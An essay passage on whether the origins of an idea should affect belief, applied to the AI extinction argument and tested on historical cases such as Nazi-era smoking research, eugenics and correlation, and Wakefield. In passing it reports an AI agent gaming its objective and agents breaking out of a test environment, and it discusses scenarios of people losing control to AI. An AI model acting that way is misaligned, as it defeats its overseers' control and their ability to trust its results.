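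In a *PLOS ONE* paper, Barnes and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students, and then 199 adults in a second experiment, a series of scientific claims. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both, and participants rated their attitude to the claim. Attacking the scientist lowered those ratings about as much as attacking the evidence, and alleging a conflict of interest lowered them about as much as alleging fraud.

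The participants were not necessarily committing the genetic fallacy, because they had no way to check the claims. That puts them near the bottom of the table above, where facts about the source should matter. The result about conflicts of interest is more worrying. A scientist who has committed fraud has shown that he will deceive people, but a scientist with a financial interest only has a motive to deceive, as many honest scientists do. Critics can therefore expect to do a lot of damage to a claim's credibility by naming a funder, whether or not the funding affected the research.

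### Which premises a lay reader can check

How much the source of the AI extinction argument should matter to a lay reader varies from premise to premise.

1. Possibility. She can use today's AI systems and compare them with those of a few years ago. Whether they will go on to beat the best humans at tasks that confer power is esoteric for now, so she needs somebody's forecast, and the forecasters disagree.
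2. Incentives. Companies' spending lets her check nearly all of this for herself.
3. Alignment difficulty. She can find out that an agent learned to put a bucket over its head, and that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Whether better training will prevent such failures is a technical question. She also depends on specialists to tell her about the systems that behaved well, since a list of failures is like the advocate's three favourable results.
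4. Power-seeking. The argument from instrumental convergence is in plain language, and so is Thorstad's objection that agents need not pursue something merely because it would be useful to them. She can assess that step about as well as most experts. She can't assess how likely a trillion dollars of damage is without relying on other people's views about future systems.
5. Disempowerment. Nobody can check this directly. She can follow a story about how people might permanently lose control, but she cannot tell which obstacles its author failed to think of. This premise is the most like the case for a fast take-off in 2005.
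6. Catastrophe. If everyone dies, she needs no expert to tell her that this would be terrible. The version in which people survive on the machines' terms takes more thought, but she does not have to take it on trust.

She also relies on Carlsmith for the division of the argument into six steps. She can check that multiplying the credences is correct, but it is harder for her to know whether he has overlooked a step that could fail or another route to the same disaster.

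Because the credences multiply, doubt about the source of a single premise can change the total a great deal. Suppose she gives each premise 0.6, for a total of about 0.05, and then realises that she accepted premise 5 because of a writer she no longer trusts, and would otherwise have given it 0.3. Her total falls by half, however carefully she checked premises 2 and 6. The same applies to reassuring sources. If she had put premise 1 at 0.1 on the word of an eminent sceptic, and would have put it at 0.6 without him, losing her trust in him should multiply her total by six.

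## Guilt by association and the charge of tainted ancestry

Suppose a doctor advises you to fast, and you then learn that a sect you dislike gives its members the same advice. The discovery could matter in three ways. It might make it less likely that fasting is healthy, for example because the claim depends on physiology that the sect made up. It might show that the doctor is unreliable, if he has been repeating whatever the sect tells him. Or it might show that promoting fasting has a downside, because every new faster is a possible recruit. That downside may be a good reason to give your money to someone else, but it doesn't affect whether fasting is healthy.

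People who argue from guilt by association often point to a real drawback of supporting a movement and then draw a conclusion about whether its claims are true. An association is a fair reason to doubt a claim only if it shows that the claim has a bad foundation or that the person making it is unreliable. The best-known attempt to show something like this about AI is Gebru and Torres's argument that the ideas behind the most ambitious AI projects descend from eugenics.

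### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

They published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it. Their subject is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any task. They ask which ideologies drive that race, and answer in roughly these steps:

1. The first wave of eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with traits they valued to have children and preventing others from doing so.
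2. Some of them wanted to go beyond perfecting humanity and create a superior species, an idea that became transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg.
3. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later promised to change people within a single generation. Modern transhumanists, who organised themselves around 1990, adopted these methods and so belong to a second wave of eugenics.
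4. The other six movements in the TESCREAL bundle grew out of transhumanism or overlap with it. All seven share members, a preoccupation with intelligence, and an expectation of paradise or doom.
5. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the organisations that are trying to build AGI.
6. As a result, racist, sexist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and its products harm marginalised people.

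Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, or even know how close they are to people who do. Their claim is about what drives the race as a whole.

### What each link passes on

Two movements can share people, a name or assumptions, but only a shared assumption can lead both into the same error. Johannes Kepler's horoscopes are no reason to doubt his laws of planetary motion, because the laws do not depend on astrology. But if engineers used the same faulty table of steel strengths to design two bridges and one collapses, the other may be unsafe too.

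Suppose a reader thinks an assumption is as likely to be true as false, and would give a claim a credence of 0.4 if the assumption were true and 0.1 if it were false. Her credence in the claim should be 0.25, and it should drop to 0.1 if she learns that the assumption is false. If the claim doesn't depend on the assumption, her credence should be the same whether the assumption is true or false, so learning that it is false should change nothing.

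Eugenics and transhumanism share a proponent, Huxley, and an assumption that some human traits are better than others and people should deliberately promote them. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", which is supposed to leave the choice to individuals, and doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. Someone who objects to eugenics only because states forced it on people will have fewer objections to transhumanism than someone who objects to ranking human traits at all. Either way, the assumption is about what people should want, and no forecast about AI follows from it.

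Transhumanism is linked to the later movements mainly through people. Globaia's section-by-section summary of the paper lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the active Extropians of the 1990s. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But people who move between movements keep only some of their ideas. If an assumption had an even chance of surviving each of four steps, it would reach the last movement one time in sixteen.

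Anyone can read what longtermists and rationalists write now to see whether the assumption is there, rather than guess from their ancestry. After a thorough reading, the ancestry adds no evidence on that question. A history like Gebru and Torres's is most useful before that point, since people seldom list their own assumptions and the history suggests which ones to look for.

Gebru thinks the link to AGI itself is "direct", and her best evidence is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-wrote the first book on AGI and wanted to build "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity. In his case, the eugenic aim of creating a superior species does seem to have survived. Yet Gebru also says that Goertzel had little influence in her part of the field. She describes today's AI companies as the product of a merger between people from the bundle and deep learning researchers from outside it,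 such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AGI projects therefore have at least two ancestries, only one of which goes back to Huxley.

Bengio's link to the bundle is a shared label. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a post in which Gebru says that he has decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, on the grounds that he was writing about "rogue AI" and citing Bostrom. If fearing rogue AI is enough to put a person in the bundle, everyone who fears it belongs there, however they came to fear it, so their membership cannot explain the fear. Gebru does suggest a cause in the Truthdig conversation, where she says that Bengio suddenly changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns about AI risk. But a conversation can also change someone's mind by giving them good arguments.

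### How much of this reaches the extinction argument

Gebru and Torres's main conclusion is about the goal of building AGI, which they think both the optimists and the worried inherited from the same source. Discrediting the goal does little to weaken the forecast that pursuing it would be dangerous. If a quasi-religious ideology is pushing companies to build AGI whatever the consequences, Carlsmith's premise about incentives becomes more likely. The paper also argues, according to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, that engineers cannot properly test the safety of a system with no defined use. That argument doesn't depend on where the idea of AGI came from, and it gives people more reason to worry about the technology.

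An inherited error is most likely to be in Carlsmith's premise about possibility. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which takes up Gebru and Torres's argument, holds that the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence. A flaw in the idea of a single scale of intelligence would weaken the extinction argument if that argument needed to rank every mind on one. But Carlsmith writes about particular abilities, such as research, engineering and persuasion, and an AI system could beat people at each of these even if general intelligence were a myth. Scott Alexander's reply to Pinker, that successive models are plainly more intelligent and will pass the human level, is more vulnerable to an objection to the single scale. But Pinker could make that objection without mentioning eugenics, and mentioning it would not make the objection stronger.

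### Two replies

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers a Twitter thread by Torres and a magazine article that used the acronym. The post does not discuss the *First Monday* paper. The blogger imagines an opponent of democracy who groups it with fascism and communism as "Demotism", or rule by the people, and then blames democracy for the victims of the other two. Anyone can invent a set that contains both the thing they want to attack and several worse things, so the method could discredit anything. This is a good answer to an argument that relies on a shared name.

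The blogger also objects that Torres treats guilt as if it passed down indefinitely, so that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would make you a eugenicist too. Effective altruism goes back to William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and the blogger says none of them is a eugenicist. Torres would dispute this in Singer's case, and cites the 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?* as endorsing infanticide for some disabled babies. The blogger says little about whether eugenic opinions are common in these movements today. One commenter on the post asks what is wrong with voluntary eugenics "anyway", but a single comment is poor evidence about a movement.

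Ozy Brennan, who wrote the Asterisk article, concedes more. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants, whatever they are made of, should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would strike a medieval peasant more than their quarrels. Brennan thinks the acronym usefully identifies the premises of a conversation, but that Torres is wrong to treat it as a creed, since an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from one particular conception of it, which includes a view about AGI's place in human history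 and contains the ideas that critics object to.

Brennan's article never discusses the paper's main claim, the eugenic lineage. It also gives two conflicting accounts of the dispute. Brennan first says that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who thinks AI might kill us all within thirty years will worry about AI more than about climate change. By the end, Brennan says they disagree "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first account is better, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen have similar hopes for the far future and still disagree about the danger.

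### Whether the fault persists

Gebru and Torres can answer that the eugenic assumptions are still present. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, makes this claim about the movement to build AGI, and Torres makes it about longtermism in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.

The evidence that Globaia lists from the paper varies in weight. In messages from 1996, leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. These messages are thirty years old and show more about the people who wrote them than about anyone's present reasoning. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk is more serious evidence. It lists "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's future, out of fear that less intelligent people are having more children than intelligent ones. That is a eugenic assumption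 in one of the field's central texts. However, it is a separate item on the list, and removing it would not change what Bostrom says about superintelligence.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also tested a metric, PELTIV, to estimate a person's likely long-run contribution. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, says that an IQ had to be above 120 to earn points, and that someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points. The scale gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to those working on AI. If an organisation rewards its members for choosing AI, their agreement that AI matters most is weaker evidence that it does. The metric does not affect Carlsmith's argument, which readers can assess without knowing anyone's score.

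Contempt for some groups of people could also distort a community's judgement about harm. But it would most likely lead the community to overlook harms to those groups, including the harms AI systems are causing now. Contempt is a poor explanation for why a community would exaggerate a catastrophe that would kill everybody.

The persistence of these attitudes matters most for the harm it does. Someone who accepts every premise of the extinction argument may still refuse to fund an institution that ranks people by IQ, without becoming any less confident in the argument.

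### The campaign of 2026

In 2026, people on the American right also attacked effective altruism. The Defense Department's slogan, "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", is a call to take one side. It contains no claim about AI, so it gives no reason to change any belief about AI.

If DataRepublican's map of the effective altruist network shows that many of the groups calling for a slowdown have the same donors, a reader who had counted them as separate voices should count fewer independent ones. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that a donation from Peter Thiel would not make the Red Cross bad. That is true, but people can inspect the Red Cross's blankets and ambulances. A group that produces forecasts relies more on trust, so people have more reason to ask who funds it. Even then, a common donor may have chosen groups that already agreed, so the map would have to show that the money changed their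 conclusions.

People have also used the April attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, against those who warn about AI. Brennan answers this kind of argument well in discussing death threats against Torres, arguing that if one person in ten thousand thinks threats are acceptable, critics will receive them, and that it is unreasonable to blame the other 9,999. Violence on behalf of a belief does not count against the belief either. John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry, for example, did not show that slavery was tolerable. The attack may still be a reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully.

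In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal answers a milder form of guilt by association. He admits that polyamory and sex parties in Berkeley will put off the average newcomer to AI safety, but complains that Newport contrasts the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm. This is also an argument from origins, but a legitimate one. Huang's company profits from the AI boom, so he might well call for calm whether or not it was justified, whereas a person's love life has no such connection with their forecasts about AI.

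A community's taste for strange ideas does affect how much its support for one should count as evidence. Suppose an eccentric community adopts 50 per cent of the strange ideas that are true and 10 per cent of those that are false, while a conventional one adopts 5 per cent of the true ones and 0.5 per cent of the false. If a reader gives a strange idea a credence of 0.01, the eccentric community's support should raise it to about 0.05, and the conventional community's to about 0.09. Singal is therefore slightly too generous to the eccentrics. But the conventional community's lack of interest should hardly lower the reader's credence, because that community ignores nearly all strange ideas, including most of the true ones.

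Some attacks link AI's critics to a foreign enemy. In NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* (spring 2026), Robert Wright describes a livestream on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held with two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts. Nathan Leamer, who runs the lobbying group Build American AI, tweeted that Sanders had let members of "CCP-controlled organizations" into his "anti innovation party". Wright points out that OpenAI's president and Andreessen help fund the super PAC behind Leamer's group. By the test Singal applied to Huang, this funding is a reason to give little weight to Leamer's word on whether regulation is unpatriotic, but it doesn't show that regulation is wise. Likewise, a Chinese institute's ties to its government are a reason to be cautious about its assurances on Chinese policy, but not to think AI is safe.

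Wright also quotes Lydia Moynihan, a *New York Post* columnist, who tried to discredit the fear of AI by writing that it had brought together socialists, Hollywood unions, organisers of the January 6 protest and Chinese officials. But groups with so little in common are unlikely to have got the fear from a single subculture. If each had decided for itself that AI could end humanity, their agreement would be stronger evidence than that of a thousand rationalists. Moynihan's list does not show that they did. A union may want a slowdown to protect its members' jobs, and a Chinese official may want one so that Chinese companies can catch up.

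## Ideas that survived bad origins and ideas that did not

Francis Galton founded the eugenics movement, to which Gebru and Torres trace AI safety. He also devised the first way to calculate a correlation, and scientists of every political persuasion now use correlations. Other ideas with ugly histories have been thoroughly discredited. People have had decades to check the claims in these older cases, so we can use them to test whether the rules for judging origins give the right answers.

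### Smoking and lung cancer

Germany had the world's strongest anti-smoking movement in the 1930s and early 1940s. *The anti-tobacco campaign of the Nazis* (Proctor, 1996) connects it with the regime's quest for racial and bodily purity. Two German studies linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1939 Franz Müller, a doctor in Cologne and a Nazi party member, compared 86 lung cancer patients, all men, with 86 healthy men of the same ages. Among the patients, 3 were non-smokers and 56 were heavy smokers, compared with 14 and 31 among the healthy men. *'Lung cancer and tobacco consumption'* (2013) reports that in 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger of Jena also found more moderate and heavy smokers among lung cancer patients. A high-ranking SS officer ran a research institute in Jena on the hazards of tobacco. Hitler gave it some of his own money, according to the Blog of the APA.

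*Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany*, by Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore, gives reasons to doubt that the regime's doctors found tobacco dangerous because the regime wanted it to be a danger to the race. German researchers had suggested the link in the 1920s, and one of the leading campaigners, Fritz Lickint, was a social democrat whom the Nazis denied promotion. The regime was also divided. Tobacco taxes supplied about a twelfth of its income, and in 1941 Goebbels blocked a national campaign against smoking. A doctor who wanted to please his superiors could not easily have known which result they wanted. Still, a foreign reader in 1943 had good reason to wait for somebody else to repeat the work.

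Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, knew of Müller's figures but collected their own in London. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients and 709 patients with other illnesses, matched by sex, age and, with few exceptions, hospital. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Doll and Hill both smoked, and they began the study doubting that cigarettes were an important cause.

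They also tested whether their interviewers had coaxed the expected answers out of people. Mistaken diagnoses had led the interviewers to believe that 209 other patients had lung cancer. If the interviewers had been pressing supposed lung cancer patients to exaggerate their smoking, these 209 would have seemed to smoke as much as the real cases, but their answers resembled those of the patients without the disease.

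According to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005), four more studies of the same design appeared within nine months, and all five reported the association. Müller's figures have held up well. Among his patients, 83 smoked and 3 did not, while among the healthy men, 72 smoked and 14 did not, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 such studies that the US Surgeon General's committee considered in 1964. So close a match is partly luck, because Müller's sample included only 17 non-smokers.

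The tobacco industry kept exploiting the German connection long after other evidence had made it irrelevant. In 1995 Philip Morris ran an advertisement showing a map of Amsterdam with a small walled-off "smoking section", which Bachinger and her colleagues read as an allusion to the ghettos.

The tobacco industry's own research also had a suspect origin. Two studies by the American Tobacco Company found no extra deaths among smokers. The Surgeon General's committee set them aside because they compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which individuals smoked. These defects were reason enough to set the studies aside, so the committee did not need to appeal to who had funded them.

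### Correlation and regression

The statistician Ronald Fisher, a lifelong smoker and a eugenicist, was one of the tobacco industry's paid advocates. He argued that some unnoticed inflammation might cause both lung cancer and a discomfort that smoking relieved. Anyone who knew about the payments had reason to give his opinion little weight, but his suggestion still needed an answer. Doll and Hill had considered whether smoking and lung cancer might share a cause, and could think of none that would lead people to smoke and then, 20 to 50 years later, produce the cancer.

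Fisher was relying on the rule that correlation does not prove causation. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, argues that Fisher, Galton and Karl Pearson had broken that rule throughout their careers. In Clayton's view, they valued correlation precisely because people mistake it for causation, which let them present eugenic policies as if they followed from the data.

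To calculate the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights, we measure how far each father is above or below the average for fathers, and how far his son is above or below the average for sons, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). We then multiply the two numbers for each pair and average the products over all the pairs. The result is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is 0.5, fathers who are two standard deviations above average have sons who are, on average, one above. This is regression to the mean. It also works in reverse, so sons who are two above average have fathers who are, on average, one above.

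Regression was bad news for Galton, who had hoped that pairing off the most successful people would produce a superior population. At first he attributed it to less distinguished ancestors. He dropped this explanation when he saw that the pattern ran in both directions and also held between different measurements of the same person, such as height and finger length. His aims may explain why he measured families, but they can hardly explain a result he did not want. The episode also does not fit Clayton's suggestion that the founders designed correlation to mislead, because Galton gave up a causal story that suited him when the data did not support it.

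Pearson's uses of the tool were less sound. In 1904 he reported that teachers' ratings of the mental qualities of brothers and sisters were correlated about as strongly as their heights or eye colours. He concluded that the qualities were inherited to the same degree, and that the remedy for national decline was to change the relative fertility of "the good and the bad stocks". But brothers and sisters share a home as well as parents, so the correlation cannot show which of the two made them alike.

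In a 1910 lecture, Pearson compared correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings' physical traits with correlations of 0.00 to 0.11 between measures such as a father's wages and his child's weight. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. The comparison was unfair because the sibling correlations reflect everything the children had in common, while a father's wages are one crude measure of a home. Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, agrees that Pearson relied too heavily on his results, and adds that his samples and scales may have lowered the environmental correlations.

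Magnello mainly argues, though, that Pearson kept his statistics largely separate from his eugenics. He took over Galton's eugenics laboratory as a favour, after telling Galton that Pearson's statistical methods were not what it needed. Its staff worked mostly with family trees and death rates. The separation was not complete, since Magnello also lists four kinds of correlation that the laboratory used.

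One of the four, the tetrachoric coefficient, shows how a founder's aims could enter a method. It applies to two traits that are each recorded as one of two labels, such as "short" or "tall", and estimates how strongly the traits would be correlated if each pair of labels divided a continuous, bell-shaped scale. Height is such a scale, but for "feeble-minded" and "normal" the scale is an assumption, and the formula returns a number whether or not the assumption holds. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Pearson's school needed this coefficient for its eugenic work. Magnello replies that many of the variables Pearson studied would not have met its conditions, and that Pearson himself thought it unsuitable where they failed. A user has to ask whether her own labels divide a real scale, whoever is right about Pearson's motives.

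Correlation is therefore a sound tool, but its early users chose what data to put into it. They treated poverty and tuberculosis as marks of bad stock, and teachers' impressions as measurements of inborn ability. Some of their habits of interpretation have lasted. Geneticists call a trait highly heritable when genetic differences account for most of its variation within a group, and people often conclude that improving the environment would be useless. Clayton counters this with an example from David Moore and David Shenk. In one neighbourhood, the only houses that catch fire are those with space heaters, so the heaters account for all of the variation in fires. The houses' flammable materials also contribute to the fires, but they account for none of the variation because every house is built of them.

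The history is a reason to look closely at the labels and the conclusions, but not to distrust the arithmetic. Doll and Hill used the chi-square test, which Pearson had devised, to check whether cancer patients smoked more heavily than other patients.

### A forgery, a crime and a fraud

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, first published in Russia in 1903, is a forgery presented as the minutes of Jewish leaders plotting to rule the world. In August 1921 Philip Graves of the London *Times* printed passages from it beside passages from an 1864 French satire by Maurice Joly, showing that the forger had copied much of the text from Joly. Joly was attacking Napoleon III, and his book does not mention a Jewish plot.

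The *Protocols* was evidence only if it was genuine minutes, so Graves's discovery removed all the support the document gave to the story. The probability of a worldwide secret government fell back to what it was before anyone produced a document, which is next to nothing. Henry Ford had already offered a different defence, that the *Protocols* fitted what was going on. But Joly had described a ruler who manipulates the press and public finance, as many governments do, so his words would seem to fit the news in 1921 whether or not anyone had conspired. The forgery kept its readers after its exposure, and the Nazis made great use of it.

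At Dachau, doctors put prisoners into freezing water to learn how long airmen might survive in a cold sea, and many of the prisoners died. The origin of the data was never a secret, and *Ethics in scientific communication* finds that people endorsed the results for almost 50 years and debated whether it was ethical to use information that might save lives. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2021) recalls in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* that the physiologist Robert Pozos asked him this question in 1988. People in this debate assumed that some of the data were useful. Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, examined the experiments as science and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. Most medical opinion accepted this, though a few scientists and ethicists still defend parts of the data.

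The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published Berger's review, judged that the experiments violated human standards so grossly that they were "not to be trusted at all" (quoted in *Nazi science*, a 1991 letter to the journal). The violations alone don't justify that conclusion, because a cruel man can still read a thermometer correctly. A better argument is that the Dachau doctors answered to no one outside the regime and their victims could not contradict them, so nothing would have stopped them from inventing results. Even this is only a reason for suspicion, and Berger's kind of examination was still necessary.

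The journalist Kristine Moe, quoted by NOVA, would allow scientists to use Nazi data only when it is clearly valid and no other source exists. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the best way to validate a surprising measurement is to reproduce it elsewhere, which makes the tainted source unnecessary. Nobody can deliberately repeat the lethal cooling experiments without committing the same crime, so once Berger had discredited the experimenters, there was little other data to replace theirs.

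Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, appeared in the *Lancet* in 1998. It described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental problems, and had no comparison group. In most cases, the child's parents or doctor linked the onset of the problems to the vaccine. British children received the vaccine early in their second year, which is also when parents often notice the first signs of autism, so some cases would have appeared soon after vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless.

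In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that Wakefield had received money from lawyers who hoped to sue the vaccine's makers. Ten of his twelve co-authors then withdrew the paper's interpretation of its findings. In 2010 the General Medical Council found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and struck him off the medical register, and the *Lancet* retracted the paper. Danish researchers who followed more than 537,000 children had already reported in 2002 that those who received the vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who did not.

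Deer's discoveries only undercut the paper, whereas the Danish figures rebutted its suggestion of a link, and would have done so even if Wakefield had been perfectly honest. Müller's paper, with 86 patients, also came from a suspect source and was too small to settle anything. The main difference between the two papers today is that larger studies by other people supported Müller's and contradicted Wakefield's.

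### What a sponsor's money predicts

Each of these cases required someone to investigate one particular source. Medical researchers have also measured how much a type of source matters on average, by comparing trials that manufacturers funded with trials they did not. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pools 75 papers that compare such trials of drugs and medical devices. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review reports risk ratios, where a ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent trials favour a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored trials do.

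| Feature of the trial | Risk ratio, sponsored to other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the trial's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

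The figure for harms is too uncertain to mean much. The sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug, and the reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks of method. They conclude that manufacturers' funding biases trials in ways these checks do not detect.

A risk ratio of 1.27 does not by itself show bias. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 80 per cent of those that work and 20 per cent of those that don't, or 50 per cent overall. At that ratio, sponsored trials favour about 63.5 per cent. Sponsors might get this result by tilting their trials to favour, say, 87 per cent of the drugs that work and 40 per cent of those that don't. A favourable sponsored trial should then leave a reader with a credence of 0.69 that the drug works, compared with 0.80 after a favourable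 independent trial. But companies might instead run fair trials and test only drugs that already look promising. In that case 72.5 per cent of the drugs they test would have to work, and a favourable sponsored trial should raise the reader's credence to 0.91.

Two other findings count against the innocent explanation. Conclusions in industry-sponsored studies match the results less often than in other studies, and a company's skill at picking drugs would not cause that. Sponsors also choose convenient comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested the drug against a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate without showing whether the drug is better than competing drugs.

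If tilting is the explanation, the discount is moderate with the invented figures. The reader's credence drops from 0.80 to 0.69, whereas learning that the result was fabricated would return it to 0.50. The people in Barnes's experiments, who marked a claim down about as much for a conflict of interest as for fraud, were therefore overreacting. An unfavourable result from a sponsor should carry slightly more weight than one from an independent trial.

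The effect varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven studies of sponsorship in surgery, five of which found the association. It may be much stronger in research on drinks. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a survey of work on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice in which none of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by manufacturers reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. The medical evidence gives critics some reason to be suspicious of an AI forecast, alarming or reassuring, because of its donors, but they cannot apply the ratio to it, because that comes from thousands of trials that asked similar questions and could be scored in the same way.

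### Other evidence, and aims that reach the content

The best predictor of an idea's fate in these cases is whether anyone could support it without the tainted source. People could do so for the ideas about smoking and correlation. The *Protocols* had no other support, and the claims about lethal cooling had very little. There was plenty of other evidence on MMR, but it contradicted the original claim.

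It also matters whether the people behind an idea shaped its content or only had a reason to study the subject. Racial hygiene may have prompted the Jena study, but it did not determine whether the patients smoked. The forger of the *Protocols* chose every accusation to suit his purpose. Pearson's aims did not alter the formula for r, but they affected the labels he applied to people and the conclusions he drew.

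How much weight a source deserves depends on whether the aims behind it shaped its content, but that weight matters less when other evidence exists. Nobody can ethically repeat the Dachau experiments, so a reader of the report has to care about the character of the men who wrote it. Readers of forecasts that people will permanently lose control to AI similarly depend on the forecasters' reasoning, though not on their morals.

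### Famous cases are a selected sample

People remember these stories because they had clear outcomes and are useful in arguments. Somebody who wants to dismiss talk of origins will mention the Nazi smoking ban, and somebody who wants to encourage it will mention Wakefield. If 1,000 ideas had bad origins and 50 of them were sound, but textbooks retold five of the sound ones and five of the others, a student would think that an idea with a bad origin has an even chance of being sound, when the chance is one in twenty. A different selection of stories could just as easily make such ideas seem less likely to be sound than they are.

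Sound ideas that people dropped because of their origins are especially hard to count, since nobody went back to check them. The Jena study was nearly one of them. Other researchers seldom cited it, and an English translation appeared only in 2001, but its conclusion survived because British and American doctors reached it separately. The Cochrane reviewers reduced this problem by searching databases for every comparison of sponsored and independent trials that met their stated criteria, whatever the result. Their modest figure of 1.27 is better evidence of how far to distrust a type of source than any of the famous stories.

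## Whether causes other than evidence explain belief in AI extinction risk

Nobody can score AI forecasts the way the Cochrane reviewers scored drug trials, so critics of AI safety have to explain why people believe in extinction risk. They have attributed the belief to religion, to old stories about machines that turn on their makers, or to the habits of one subculture. By the checklist for debunkers, each explanation undermines the belief only if the causal story is true, the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the danger was real, and believers have no other support for it.

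After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes both. The burst of public attention to Coxon's warning needs a separate explanation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people gave much the same warning, and thinks this one differed in reach and political timing. Those differences may explain why the warning spread, but they don't explain why Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone.

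### Doom as an inherited apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known academic case for the religious explanation in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular robotics books by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to live there in purified bodies. In the robotics books, people enter the new world by copying their minds into machines.

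Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned writer, applies a similar idea in *More Everything Forever* (2025) to the people who now build and fear AI. He calls their outlook the "ideology of technological salvation". The political scientist Henry Farrell sets out Becker's case in a review in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Yudkowsky and his peers expect a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong. Their outlook even includes a version of hell in Roko's Basilisk, a rationalist thought experiment in which a future AI forever torments anyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Farrell compares these thinkers to the alchemists who lived off the Emperor Rudolf II, and stresses that their ideas are much older than the working technology. This is the strongest point in the argument, because nobody can have based a belief on the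 behaviour of systems that did not yet exist.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect to upload their consciousness and merge with the machines that will succeed our species. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that some prominent people in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but adds that many others had been thinking soberly about the risks for years.

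Apocalyptic religion plausibly explains why some people believe AI could cause human extinction, but the resemblance between the two is weak evidence that it does. Any forecast that everyone may die will sound like an apocalypse. People have long described nuclear war as Armageddon, and nuclear weapons are a real danger. A critic would need stronger evidence, such as a finding that people raised with apocalyptic beliefs are more easily persuaded of AI risk, or a step in the argument that only a believer in salvation would accept.

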